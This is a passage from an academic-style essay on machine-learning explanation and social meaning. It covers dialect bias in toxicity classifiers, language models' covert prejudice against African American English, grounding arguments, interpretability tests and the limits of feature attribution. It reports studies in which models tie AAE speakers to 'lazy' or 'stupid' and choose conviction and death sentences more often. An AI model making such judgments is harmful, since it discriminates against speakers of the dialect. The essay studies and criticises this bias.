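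The objection is right about that question, but not about why Black patients score lower than equally sick White patients. The computation can't fully answer this because it deals only with costs, and the question is about sickness. The two are connected by how the health system spends money. Smart and Kasirzadeh call such explanations "external" to the model and want to add them to model-based ones, so much of the remaining disagreement is about whether to call them interpretations of the model.

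A more serious weakness is that structural explanations can be vague. "Unequal access to care" could mean that clinics are too far away, that patients can't afford treatment, or that doctors order fewer tests for Black patients. These causes need different remedies, since a new clinic might reduce the spending gap if distance is the problem but do little if doctors' decisions are. The $1,800 figure doesn't distinguish between these causes, so a structural explanation needs the same kinds of causal evidence as any other claim about what would happen under an intervention.

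A classifier can learn a small part of what such an explanation describes. Glocker and colleagues note that fairness may sometimes require a model to use information about group membership, and the invented programme shows how. A network trained to predict the number of conditions from cost and race would learn

conditions = (cost + 1,800 × B) / 3,000

where B is 1 for Black patients and 0 for White patients. The network would correct for unequal spending, but it would represent the inequality only as a number to add. If better access closed the gap, a Black patient with four conditions would cost $12,000, and the network would predict 4.6 conditions until someone retrained it.

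## Meaning and unstated background in language

Annotators sometimes mistake a dialect for abuse, and classifiers learn the mistake from their labels. Many Black Americans speak African American English (AAE), a variety of English with its own consistent grammar. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from Perspective, a tool that websites use to score comments for toxicity. Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6 per cent and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95 per cent, though AAE speakers understand the two as equally harmless.

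Sap and colleagues trained classifiers on two widely used sets of tweets that crowd workers had labelled. They estimated each tweet's dialect with a program that relates words to the racial make-up of the places where people tweet them.

| Tweets wrongly flagged | AAE | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| As "offensive" (first data set) | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| As "abusive" (second data set) | 26.0% | 4.5% |

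These are shares of tweets that the annotators had not put in that category, so the classifiers did more than reproduce the labels they learned from. Overall accuracy would have hidden the problem. The first classifier correctly labelled 94.3 per cent of AAE tweets but only 87.5 per cent of White-aligned ones, presumably because most AAE tweets in that data set carried the "offensive" label. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five sets of tweets.

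Sap and colleagues then asked new workers whether tweets could be offensive to anyone. For AAE tweets, 42.5 per cent of the answers were "yes". The share fell to 33.1 per cent when the researchers mentioned the tweet's dialect in the instructions, and to 30.1 per cent when they asked workers to consider the author's likely race. With "maybe" counted as half, the average fell from 0.55 to 0.44 in both cases. Some workers may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, but others probably realised that they had misjudged who was speaking and to whom.

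The program that identified the dialect reads only a tweet's words, so the extra information given to the workers was already in the text. With better labels, a classifier could learn to make fewer of these mistakes without any new inputs. But better labels would not give it the information to determine whether a particular tweet greets a friend or mocks a stranger. Annotators also differ in more than their knowledge of dialects. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2022 study in which people with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

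### Newer models and reclaimed slurs

Perspective API's last day is 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and many platforms are turning to language models instead. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight such systems on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs that some members of the targeted groups have reclaimed as terms of pride or friendship. At least five annotators from the relevant community had judged each post.

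On a scale where 0 is chance agreement with the annotators' majority and 1 is perfect agreement, the systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30 across all posts. On the n-word, the best score was 0.04 and nearly all the others were negative. About 59 per cent of the posts used the slur in a reclaimed sense, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have beaten most of the systems on accuracy.

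These results may exaggerate the models' lack of social knowledge. The annotators answered assuming that each post's author belonged to the group, but the models' task definition doesn't mention this assumption. WildGuard, one of the worst systems, flagged every reclaimed post, but it was designed to judge requests to chatbots, and the posts were not requests. The models also date from the time of GPT-4o and Llama 3, so newer ones may do better.

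### Covert prejudice

A language model can also infer something about a speaker from dialect and then use it against that speaker. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, showed models 2,019 AAE tweets and translations of them into Standard American English. One speaker writes "they be feelin too real" about bad dreams, for example, and the other "they feel too real". The researchers then measured how probable the models found various descriptions of the speaker. For a word such as "lazy", one can average this quantity over the pairs:

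ln [P("lazy" | AAE version) / P("lazy" | standard version)]

If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 2 per cent after the first version of a tweet and 1 per cent after the second, the value is 0.69. The prompts did not mention race.

The models associated African American English (AAE) with words such as "lazy", "stupid" and "ignorant". In imaginary trials where the defendant's words were the only evidence, they chose to convict in 68.7 per cent of cases with AAE and 62.1 per cent with standard English. For a defendant guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7 per cent of cases with AAE and 22.8 per cent with standard English. When Hofmann and colleagues asked directly about African Americans, GPT-4 gave only positive descriptions. Training on human feedback had made models' explicit descriptions of the group more positive but had no clear effect on their associations with AAE.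 Tests with Appalachian English and misspelt text suggested that these associations were not just a response to any departure from standard English.

These associations are social knowledge only in a limited sense. A model that represented the stereotype as something people believe could predict that a prejudiced employer would reject an AAE speaker, and still judge the speaker fairly itself. The models in the study reproduced the prejudice in their own judgments, which they could do without representing it that way.

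More recent models still show the pattern. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) had three models rate the same pairs of tweets for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The gap between dialects grew when the models rated both versions together, with the average effect size rising by about 52 per cent for DeepSeek-V3. Naming the dialects in these comparisons often widened the gap further. Kondapally and colleagues say this contradicts the earlier study, but Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans as a group, whereas Kondapally and colleagues told the models which dialect a tweet was in. A model may have learned to describe a group favourably without learning to rate its dialect fairly.

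Part of the reason may be that models see little of the dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) gives estimates of between 0.007 and 0.18 per cent for its share of documents in major training sets. But models do learn to recognise it. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) trained probes on nine small models, and the probes distinguished AAE from standard English more than 99 per cent of the time. This is unsurprising, since the difference is visible in the spelling and grammar. The models' accuracy on reasoning problems is more informative. It fell by about 3 percentage points when the same problems were in AAE, compared with at most 1.2 points for misspelt or translated versions. GPT-5.5 also did worse on AAE.

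The models also seem to represent more of the dialect than they normally use. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that after "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of six open models preferred the continuation "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". The researchers averaged the difference between the models' activations for matched texts in African American English and standard English, and added the resulting direction to four layers while the models ran. Without further training, this shifted the models towards continuing in the user's dialect about twice as much as the best alternative method did.

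### The octopus argument

The workers in Sap and colleagues' experiment judged the same words differently once they thought about the speaker. In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that meaning in general depends on something beyond the words, so a model trained only on words can't learn it. Their argument has three premises:

- Meaning is a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate, which is usually about something outside language.
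- The training data of a language model contain only form, the expressions themselves.
- Nobody can learn a relation by seeing only one side of it.

Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns which messages tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of the islanders. Its replies are convincing during small talk. Then the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to fight it off with some sticks. They think the octopus would have no useful answer, because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

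They also tried a message like this on GPT-2, a language model of the time, and its advice was useless. Current models can give sensible advice about bears, but that doesn't refute the argument, because their training data included plenty of it, while the octopus could learn only from two people's conversation.

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill disputed this account of meaning in 2022, arguing that a word's meaning depends largely on its conceptual role, which is how the concept it expresses relates to other concepts. People understand "perpetual motion machine" although it refers to nothing. Their argument is especially plausible for social terms. Someone who knows how "mortgage" relates to "loan", "house", "interest" and "repossession" knows most of what the word means, and seeing a mortgage document would add little. The argument is less plausible for "red", or for a slur whose force depends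 on who says it to whom.

Others dispute the claim that text is only form, because what people see and do in the world influences what they write. Bender and Koller imagine a model trained on Java programs that never sees what the programs do when they run, and they think it could not learn to run one. They acknowledge that real collections of programs include tests, which state the correct output for a given input, but reply that a learner would need some built-in way of interpreting the tests. Othello-GPT casts doubt on this reply, because it learned to model the state of the board although its designers gave it no way of interpreting moves.

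Othello-GPT also shows a limit of learning from only one side of the relation between tokens and squares. The network learned how the squares relate to each other but not which physical square each token names. An Othello board at the start of a game looks the same when rotated 180 degrees, discs included, so in a training set of random legal games, every game is as probable as the same game played on the opposite squares. Nothing in the network's training would therefore determine which of two opposite corners on a real board a given token stood for.

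Ordinary text has fewer symmetries of this kind. If "left" and "right" were swapped throughout, the text would describe most people as left-handed and place the heart on the wrong side of the body, so a learner who knew something about bodies could detect the swap. Text may therefore do much more than a list of Othello moves to narrow down what its symbols stand for. But even if only one way of matching words to things fits all the text, we still need to explain why the match makes a word refer to a thing.

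Bender and Koller limit their conclusion to models trained on form alone. It does not cover current chatbots, which engineers also train on people's preferences and on problems with checkable solutions.

### Grounding words in the world

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the question of how symbols refer to things the "symbol grounding problem". He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition would lead only to more symbols. A computer that handles symbols only by their shapes is in the same position. Any meaning its symbols have comes from the people who interpret them. Harnad concluded that some symbols must get their meaning from something other than definitions.

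Classifiers were central to his own solution. A system would first learn to sort what it senses into categories such as "horse" and "striped", and he suggested using neural networks for this. It could then combine those category names to define new ones, such as "zebra" for a striped horse.

This account works well for "zebra" but poorly for social words. Chen and colleagues trained networks that could sort X-rays by type of insurance better than chance, but this does not show that the networks learned what "Medicaid" means, because the images contained traces of the category but not the rules that determine who belongs to it.

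A single picture is also not enough to show what many verbs mean, because an image of an open door does not show anyone opening it. In *Learning Words by Simulating Worlds*, Ma, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained a model on pairs of images from before and after an action, with a sentence describing the action. The model had already learned to process images but had not been trained on words. Some versions learned only to predict the words of the sentence from the images, while others also learned to predict one image from the other image and the sentence.

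Predicting images helped the model learn verbs more than nouns. It helped most with verbs that describe a result, such as "slice" and "fill", and less with verbs that describe a manner of moving. For verb-noun combinations absent from the training data, the average surprisal of the verb (the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability) fell from 8.53 to 8.05 bits, which corresponds to a probability about 40 per cent higher. The benefit disappeared when only a third of the training examples required words as output. The model had therefore learned something about words from how actions change things, but a before-and-after picture would help less with "promise" or "insult", which may change nothing in view.

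Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argued in 2023 that a language model can refer to things without seeing them. In their "vector grounding problem", the symbols are vectors of activations rather than words in a dictionary. They distinguish several meanings of "grounding", such as links to the senses and links to a conversation, and argue that only reference matters for Harnad's problem. On their account, a vector refers to something in the world when it carries information about that thing through some causal chain and has acquired the function of carrying that information through a process of selection, as a heart acquired the function of pumping blood through evolution.

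Language models can meet the condition about information because people who observe the world write the text the models train on. The condition about selection is harder to meet, because training on text rewards the model for predicting words, whether or not they are true. Mollo and Millière point to later training on people's preferences as a way to meet it. Suppose raters prefer the answer that water boils at about 70 °C on top of Everest to the answer that it boils at 100 °C. Training then strengthens whatever inner states led to the first answer, and does so because that answer fits the world. Mollo and Millière also think training on text alone may be enough in some limited domains.

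Their account requires more than Geiger and colleagues' conditions for representation, because it depends on a model's history as well as its present workings. It explains how errors are possible, since a state with a function can fail to perform it. But raters reward answers they believe are true. If most of them wrongly believed that water boils at 100 °C everywhere, training on their ratings would select states that track that belief. In this respect, a rater's preference is a proxy label, like the cost of a patient's care. Training on problems with checkable solutions avoids this difficulty if the check does not depend on opinion, as when a computer runs a program the model wrote. No such check exists for whether a remark is insulting, because that depends partly on how people take it.

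### Background that nobody can write down

Even when a word has a clear reference, much of what the speaker means is unstated. The philosopher John Searle compared "cut the grass" with "cut the cake". "Cut" has the same literal meaning in both, yet someone who ran a mower over the cake or stabbed the lawn with a knife would not have done what the speaker asked. A rule that people cut grass with a mower would fail on a farm that sells turf in strips, where slicing the grass might be right. Any rule that covered the turf farm would have exceptions too, and each sentence added to state a rule would itself need interpreting.

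Searle concluded that understanding rests on what he called the Background, a set of abilities and habits that are not beliefs or statements. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had argued since the 1960s that artificial intelligence would fail for a similar reason. AI programs worked with explicit facts and rules, whereas people rely on skills they acquire by having bodies and growing up in a culture. Cyc, which began in 1984, was a project of the kind he criticised, an attempt to write down common sense as a huge collection of facts.

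The argument against Cyc does not carry over directly to a trained network, because a language model's weights are numbers learned in training, not statements that someone wrote. A model can learn to continue "cut the grass" and "cut the cake" differently without storing a rule about either, and the turf farm is another context that affects its predictions. If the problem with earlier programs was that they needed everything stated explicitly, learned weights avoid it.

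In the 1990s, Dreyfus accepted that neural networks don't need explicit facts or rules, but he questioned their inductive bias. He thought a network would generalise from its examples in ways that people find sensible only if it shared enough of their needs, bodies and experience. He told a story, probably apocryphal, of a network that seemed to detect tanks in photographs but had learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones.

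The toxicity classifiers partly support him. They learned from their labels the rule that AAE tends to be offensive, which its speakers would reject. But the annotators had human bodies and needs, and many of them misjudged the same tweets. They seem to have been unfamiliar with one community's way of speaking, so having a body and growing up in some culture is not enough to interpret the tweets correctly.

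A short instruction about dialect or race changed many of the workers' answers, which suggests that people can state at least part of the missing background. The instruction may have worked because the workers already knew a great deal about how friends talk to each other. Chance and Chang tried something similar with models by adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory uses to the prompt. The definitions improved the scores of GPT-4o and Gemma 2 but lowered those of Llama 3 and WildChat. The models' explanations also repeated the definitions' vocabulary whichever answer they gave. With ShieldGemma, a statement that reclaimed language is allowed lowered the estimated probability of a violation by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang call this drop uniform, but the difference suggests that the model could apply the statement a little better than chance.

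Searle's regress would lead us to expect these mixed results, since a definition helps only a reader who can already apply it. But some models did improve, so the results don't show that models can't acquire that ability.

Searle would not have accepted learned weights as a Background in any case. He used his Chinese room thought experiment to argue separately that running a program is not enough for understanding, and a trained network is a program. But that objection would apply even to a network that responded to every request about grass and cake as people do, so it doesn't depend on whether the background can be put into words.

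### Beliefs and intentions in model internals

To tell a friendly slur from a hostile one, people often need to work out what the speaker believes and intends. Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to others "theory of mind". Linguists call the way people work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words, as with irony, "pragmatics". *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp et al., 2026) investigates whether language models use the same mechanisms for both. If they do, that would be some evidence that they have a general model of other minds rather than separate tricks for each kind of test.

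Researchers gave 48 open models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, multiple-choice questions from 22 data sets on theory of mind and 16 on pragmatics. Models that did well on one kind of question tended to do well on the other, with a correlation of 0.68. A model's score on theory of mind also predicted its score on pragmatics better than its scores on two tests of general language ability did, which suggests that the correlation doesn't just reflect some models being better at everything.

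The researchers then looked for the units involved, using a method from brain research that compares activity during two closely matched tasks. In one story, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl, and Mia moves them to a drawer while he is out. The model has to complete a sentence about where Tom will look first. In a matching story without beliefs, a bus company changes its timetable but old printed copies remain in use, and the question is what the old copies show. Both stories include out-of-date information, but only Tom's includes a person's false belief. Other sets of stories covered economic games, moral responsibility, and irony or deceit. GPT-5 wrote 100 new stories for each condition, following examples from earlier brain studies.

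In 20 of the models, Tsvilodub and colleagues picked out the units (up to 1 per cent of the total) whose activations differed most between the two kinds of story. They set those units to zero and tested the models again. As a control, they did the same with an equal number of units that responded almost identically to both kinds of story.

| Comparison | Estimated drop or difference | 95% interval |
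|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind: drop after removing selected units | 0.25 | 0.14 to 0.35 |
| Theory of mind: extra drop compared with control units | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| Pragmatics: drop after removing selected units | 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.39 |
| Pragmatics: extra drop compared with control units | 0.07 | 0.02 to 0.12 |
| General language: drop after removing selected units | 0.13 | −0.10 to 0.35 |
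| Pragmatics: extra drop compared with general language | 0.17 | −0.07 to 0.41 |

If these figures are in log-odds, as is normal in such analyses, a drop of 0.25 would take a model from 60 per cent correct to about 54 per cent. An extra 0.06 would amount to about 1.5 percentage points. Most of the damage therefore also occurred when the researchers removed the control units, and only a small part was specific to units that respond to beliefs.

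Tsvilodub and colleagues had also predicted that removing the selected units would harm pragmatic ability more than general language ability. The estimated effect is in that direction, but its interval includes zero, so the data do not confirm the prediction. The researchers describe their evidence for shared mechanisms as suggestive, which seems right.

The results also depended on which stories the researchers used to find the units. Units found with stories about false beliefs and economic games produced most of the effect. Units found with stories about irony and deceit, which one would expect to matter most for pragmatics, did not have the predicted effect, a result the researchers call puzzling.

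The overlap between the two abilities may not be specifically social. Tsvilodub and colleagues also tested some of the models on keeping track of objects, such as what is in which box. Removing the selected units reduced performance on this task about as much as it did on theory of mind and pragmatics. Answering the question about Tom requires keeping track of where the keys are and where they were before. A mechanism for tracking objects could therefore contribute to the right answer without representing what anyone believes.

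Setting units to zero can't distinguish these possibilities, because it shows only that the units affect the model's answers, not what they represent. A more informative experiment would change the content of the supposed belief. Researchers could record the model's activations on a story in which Tom sees Mia move the keys, then copy the relevant ones into its run on the story in which he doesn't. If those activations represent Tom's belief, the model should predict that he will look in the drawer, while its answer about where the keys are should stay the same.

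The tests were also all in English and mostly used short, artificial stories, many of them about false beliefs. A speaker's intention in a real conversation can depend on local customs that such stories leave out. The same experiment could be run on Chance and Chang's posts, using a model that distinguishes reclaimed from derogatory slurs more accurately than random guessing. If removing the units selected with the belief stories reduced that accuracy more than removing control units did, this would be evidence that the model uses the same mechanism to interpret what real speakers mean.

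## What an account of a model's internals explains

If researchers found the units that a language model uses to tell a reclaimed slur from a hostile one, they would learn how the model tells them apart, but not how people do. Scientists often explain a model to learn about people, diseases or materials, and for that they need some reason to think the model works the same way as what it represents.

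In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin argue that the two checks scientists usually make are not enough. Scientists check that the model is reliable, meaning that its predictions match what happens, and that the explanation is faithful, meaning that it correctly describes what the model computes. In Oh and Jin's chain from phenomenon to model to explanation, the first check tests the link between phenomenon and model, and the second tests the link between model and explanation.

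Their argument has four premises:

- Reliability depends only on whether the model's outputs match outcomes in the world.
- Faithfulness depends only on whether the explanation matches the model.
- A claim about how a phenomenon works is true only if the phenomenon has the causes or mechanisms that the claim describes.
- Models with different internal structures can produce the same outputs.

A scientist can therefore have a reliable model, a faithful explanation of it and a false belief about how the phenomenon works.

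### A perfectly accurate model

This gap remains even if the model never makes a mistake. For example, a hallway light might have a switch at each end, with an upper and a lower wire running between them. A raised switch connects to the upper wire and a lowered one to the lower wire. The light comes on when both switches connect to the same wire.

One model of the light checks whether the switches connect to the same wire. Another counts the raised switches and predicts that the light is on if the total is even. Both are right for all four combinations of switch positions.

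| Switches | Raised switches | Light | Light after someone cuts the upper wire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both up | 2 | On | Off |
| First up, second down | 1 | Off | Off |
| First down, second up | 1 | Off | Off |
| Both down | 0 | On | On |

A faithful explanation of the counting model would describe a count and a test for even numbers. Anyone who read it as a description of the wiring would look for a counter that doesn't exist and could not predict the effect of cutting a wire.

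One could object that the counting model is imperfect because it fails once the upper wire is cut. A reliability test that included cut wires would have separated the two models. Richens and Everitt's theorem supports this objection by showing that an agent that copes with enough interventions must have learned an approximate causal model. Oh and Jin count interventions on the phenomenon as outside evidence, so the disagreement is partly about what a reliability test includes. The argument holds for ordinary test sets, which contain few interventions.

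Their reason is too strong, though. They argue that a scientist's credentials can't justify a true belief if those credentials would be just as good were the belief false. But a positive medical test looks the same whether or not the patient is ill, and it still supports a diagnosis if false positives are rare. Similarly, if nine out of ten equally accurate models in some field had been found to share the structure of what they modelled, accuracy would be decent evidence that the next one did too. The scientist would have to know that track record, however, which comes from outside the model and its explanation. This still supports the narrower conclusion that reliability and faithfulness are not enough on their own.

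Engineers can also build causal assumptions into a model. If the assumptions are right, a faithful explanation of the model describes real structure. Oh and Jin reply that the engineers supplied that structure themselves. The assumptions might fix which steps the model goes through, but it could still carry out each step in a way that resembles nothing in the phenomenon.

### Evidence for the link

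In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan (2022) also thinks that the crucial evidence comes from outside the model. She argues that the main obstacle to understanding is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting a model to its target, rather than the model's opacity.

Schelling's checkerboard model of segregation is easy to follow, but on its own it explains only how segregation could come about (a how-possibly explanation). Explaining how it actually comes about (a how-actually explanation) also requires evidence that people in real cities move because too few of their neighbours are like them. Knowing the path of every counter on the board would not have provided that evidence, and researchers found some limited evidence only about 20 years later.

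Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque. One identifies skin cancer from photographs. Doctors already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance can indicate cancer, so she thinks the network can help them understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy.

The link is weaker for Deep Patient, a network that used the medical records of about 700,000 people to predict 78 conditions. It did surprisingly badly at predicting diabetes without complications. Its developers suspected this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so a record of the test is little help in predicting who will get the disease. Sullivan infers that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests. It can suggest correlations to investigate, but it doesn't explain why patients become ill.

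Sullivan's third example is a network that predicts sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. Given five pictures of each person, it picked out the gay person from a pair 91 per cent of the time for men and 83 per cent for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both orientation and the shape of the face. But the network also used grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, which the theory does not cover. Sullivan also cites other evidence against the theory.

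The comparison shows that opacity can't account for the differences between these cases. It does not show that knowledge of a model's workings is unnecessary, and Sullivan accepts that we gain little understanding from a model if we know only its inputs and outputs. She relies on saliency maps to catch networks that use irrelevant cues. These maps highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output.

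Oh and Jin describe networks that DeGrave and colleagues trained in 2021 to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Saliency maps highlighted the edges of the images and the markers that distinguish the left side of the body from the right. Swapping a marker between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size, so the networks did use the markers. The markers were useful because the positive and negative images came from different sources. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance. Good evidence that COVID-19 changes the appearance of the lungs would not have been a reason to trust these networks, and nobody could have known that without finding out what they used.

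A patient's posture during the X-ray would be a harder shortcut to detect. If sick patients held themselves differently from healthy ones at every hospital, a network could rely on posture and still pass every test on ordinary images. An image of a sick patient in a healthy patient's posture would reveal the problem, but one might never turn up by chance. Someone who knew enough about the disease and about X-rays would have to arrange it.

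### What a loan rule leaves out

Even complete knowledge of a model can leave practical questions unanswered. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, give the example of a bank whose model approves a loan when

income + 5 × savings ≥ $225,000

An applicant with an income of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 reaches only $200,000. If savings stay fixed, income has to rise by $25,000. This is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to the inputs that would change the output.

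But people who earn more often save more. If each extra dollar of income adds 30 cents to savings, it adds 1 + 5 × 0.30 = 2.50 dollars to the total. A $10,000 increase in income is then enough, because it brings income to $85,000 and savings to $28,000. The answer would be different again for someone who takes a better-paid job in an expensive city and has to draw on savings to live there.

| Change in savings per extra dollar of income | Increase in the total | Rise in income needed |
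|---|---|---|
| None | $1.00 | $25,000 |
| 30 cents more | $2.50 | $10,000 |
| 10 cents less | $0.50 | $50,000 |

The bank uses the same rule in every row. Anyone can read the whole rule, but it doesn't describe how this applicant's savings depend on income. A neural network could compute the same rule without that information, so probing its activations might not reveal it.

Karimi and colleagues prove that following a counterfactual explanation generally produces the inputs it describes only if the features a person changes don't affect other features. Otherwise, the person must also hold those other features fixed, which may be difficult or impossible. For example, a farmer advised to grow rice at a higher altitude will also have colder fields, so the predicted harvest may not improve at all.

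Karimi and colleagues used German credit data to compare advice that ignored causes with advice based on a causal model. A classifier had labelled a 32-year-old man who wanted to borrow $1,938 over 24 months as a risky customer. The advice that ignored causes was to wait six years, while the causal advice was to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period. Across 50 applicants, following the advice that ignored causes took 39 per cent more effort on average with one type of classifier and 65 per cent more with another. These figures depend on a causal diagram that the researchers assumed and equations they fitted to data. Karimi and colleagues admit that the true causal model is rarely known. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues later proposed a probabilistic method for such cases in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*.

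Advice that correctly tells an applicant how to get approved may not make the applicant a better borrower. The applicant could borrow $5,000 from a relative, put it in the bank and reach $225,000. The model would approve the loan, although the applicant would now have another debt and might be less likely to repay.

### Naming what a model uses

In the loan rule, people chose the names "income" and "savings" before anyone built the model. The units inside a neural network have no names until researchers supply them. Suppose a unit is active for patients who later die, and a researcher calls it "illness severity". From what they know about illness, readers will assume that the unit becomes more active as a patient gets sicker and doesn't respond when a doctor merely orders another test, but the unit may not behave that way.

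A name can also hide what a model uses. The paper on the sexual-orientation network refers to "facial features", which suggests the shape of the face, but part of the evidence was grooming. A unit in Deep Patient that someone named "diabetes risk" might partly reflect whether a doctor had thought a test worthwhile.

Researchers can check the name given to a unit by looking for cases where a rival name would imply a different activation. A seriously ill patient who has had few tests should produce high activation if the unit tracks severity, and low activation if it tracks testing. A mildly ill patient who has had many tests should produce the reverse. Researchers should choose the name before looking at these cases, because it is easy to find a name that fits afterwards.

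Researchers can also edit the input, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers on X-rays. Changing a unit's activation directly gives less evidence about whether the unit's name is accurate. If raising the activation of the "severity" unit raises the predicted risk of death, the model uses that unit, but raising the activation of a unit that tracks testing could have the same effect.

Some features are only correlated with the ones a model uses. In *Explaining The Behavior Of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms With Causal Learning*, Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020) tested a statistical method for detecting such features. They generated 5,000 images of bars, circles and rectangles, with labels that depended only on vertical bars and circles. Rectangles appeared more often in images with circles, so they were also associated with positive labels.

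The researchers trained a network on the images. They gave a causal discovery algorithm the network's predictions and a list of the shapes in each image, but left circles off the list. According to the algorithm's output, vertical bars might affect the predictions, while rectangles did not but shared some unlisted cause with them. This matches how the researchers produced the labels. But the network was right on only 81 per cent of new images, and it might have learned to use rectangles as well. Adding a rectangle to an image and running the network again would test this more directly.

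These tests can show what a unit responds to and whether a model uses it, but a social term usually implies more than that. Gichoya and colleagues trained networks to predict the race that patients reported. If researchers found a direction in the activations that tracked those reports better than it tracked body weight or the view of the chest, they would have good reason to call it "reported race" rather than "weight". But the word "race" also makes readers think of ancestry, law and discrimination, which the direction might not represent.

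### The limits of feature attribution

Many explanation methods assign each named input a number for its contribution to the output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that two of the most popular, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, can fail even to describe how a model responds to small changes in its inputs.

Both methods are "complete", which means that the numbers for all the features add up to

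output for this case − average output for a comparison group

They are also "linear", meaning that if a model only adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the number it would get on its own.

Completeness causes a problem even when a model uses only one feature. Suppose a model that uses only income gives one applicant a 0.6 probability of approval, and the average for the comparison group is 0.5. Completeness requires income's score to be the difference, 0.1. But the probability could be rising or falling with income at the applicant's level without changing either number, so the score doesn't show whether earning a little more would help.

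Bilodeau and colleagues show that this problem is general. Suppose a user wants to know whether a small increase in one feature would raise the output, and decides from the attribution alone. Let sensitivity be the lowest probability of a correct "yes", over all models where the answer is yes, and specificity the lowest probability of a correct "no". For any complete and linear method,

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

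A coin toss also achieves 1. The theorem assumes that the model could be any member of a rich family, such as fairly large neural networks, and that the comparison group includes cases outside the small range the user cares about. The theorem also applies to the question of whether a feature has any effect nearby. A 2021 study of cancer trials inferred from near-zero attributions that a rule for admitting patients had no effect on the survival results, which does not follow in general.

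This is a worst-case result, and it might not hold for trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image data sets. They tested whether attribution methods could be used to predict if raising a feature would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Methods that examine only the model's behaviour on inputs near the one being explained sometimes did much better on tables, but every method was close to guessing on images.

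The theorems do not rule out several kinds of explanation. If a model is linear, most attribution methods describe it correctly. The gradient, which is the slope of the output at a given input, shows whether the output is sensitive to a sufficiently small change in a feature. Users can also change the inputs and run the model again many times, which tests this sensitivity directly but can take a lot of computation. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect a network's use of a ten-pixel watermark more than 90 per cent of the time, under certain assumptions about how quickly the output can change.

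Even a correct attribution may not hold for another network trained on the same data. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports that retraining from a different random start changed SHAP's top feature in 68 per cent of 77 public data sets. It also proves that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete all at once when features are collinear, meaning roughly that they carry the same information. If borrowers' incomes and savings rise and fall together, one network may rely mainly on income and another on savings. Both attributions could be faithful, but the borrowers are the same, so the change in ranking does not help a bank understand why people default.

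### Explanations as a source of hypotheses

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) accepts that post-hoc explanations are imperfect but argues that they can still contribute to science. Scientists often make progress with deliberate simplifications, and an approximate account of a model can suggest a hypothesis for them to test against the world. Oh recommends choosing an explanation method to suit the task.

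This defence is plausible because a hypothesis can be worth testing even if it is probably false. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 genes affect a disease and a laboratory can test only 50. If it picks them at random, it will find 0.5 relevant genes on average. If an explanation's top 50 include five relevant genes, the laboratory does ten times better, even though 45 of the suggestions are wrong. But that advantage has to be shown, because if an attribution method does no better than chance at finding what the network uses, there is little reason to expect its list to beat a random one.

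In their later paper, Oh and Jin add that people need outside knowledge even to treat an explanation as a candidate hypothesis. The saliency maps of the COVID-19 networks highlighted cloudy areas of the lung and the side markers in the same way. Only people who knew about lungs and the source of the images could tell which was worth investigating. This requirement may be too strict at the start of a new field, where scientists sometimes have little theory and test whatever looks promising. They would still need an experiment before claiming to have found a cause.

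### Explanations in medicine

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that explanations of medical models encourage false causal beliefs, which can harm patients because doctors use the models' output to decide what to do. Most of these models learn associations. A doctor who sees associations that look medically sensible may treat them as causes and try to act on them. One of London's examples is a model that links a negative cocaine test in a patient's record to a higher chance of returning to hospital, a link that does not tell a doctor what to change.

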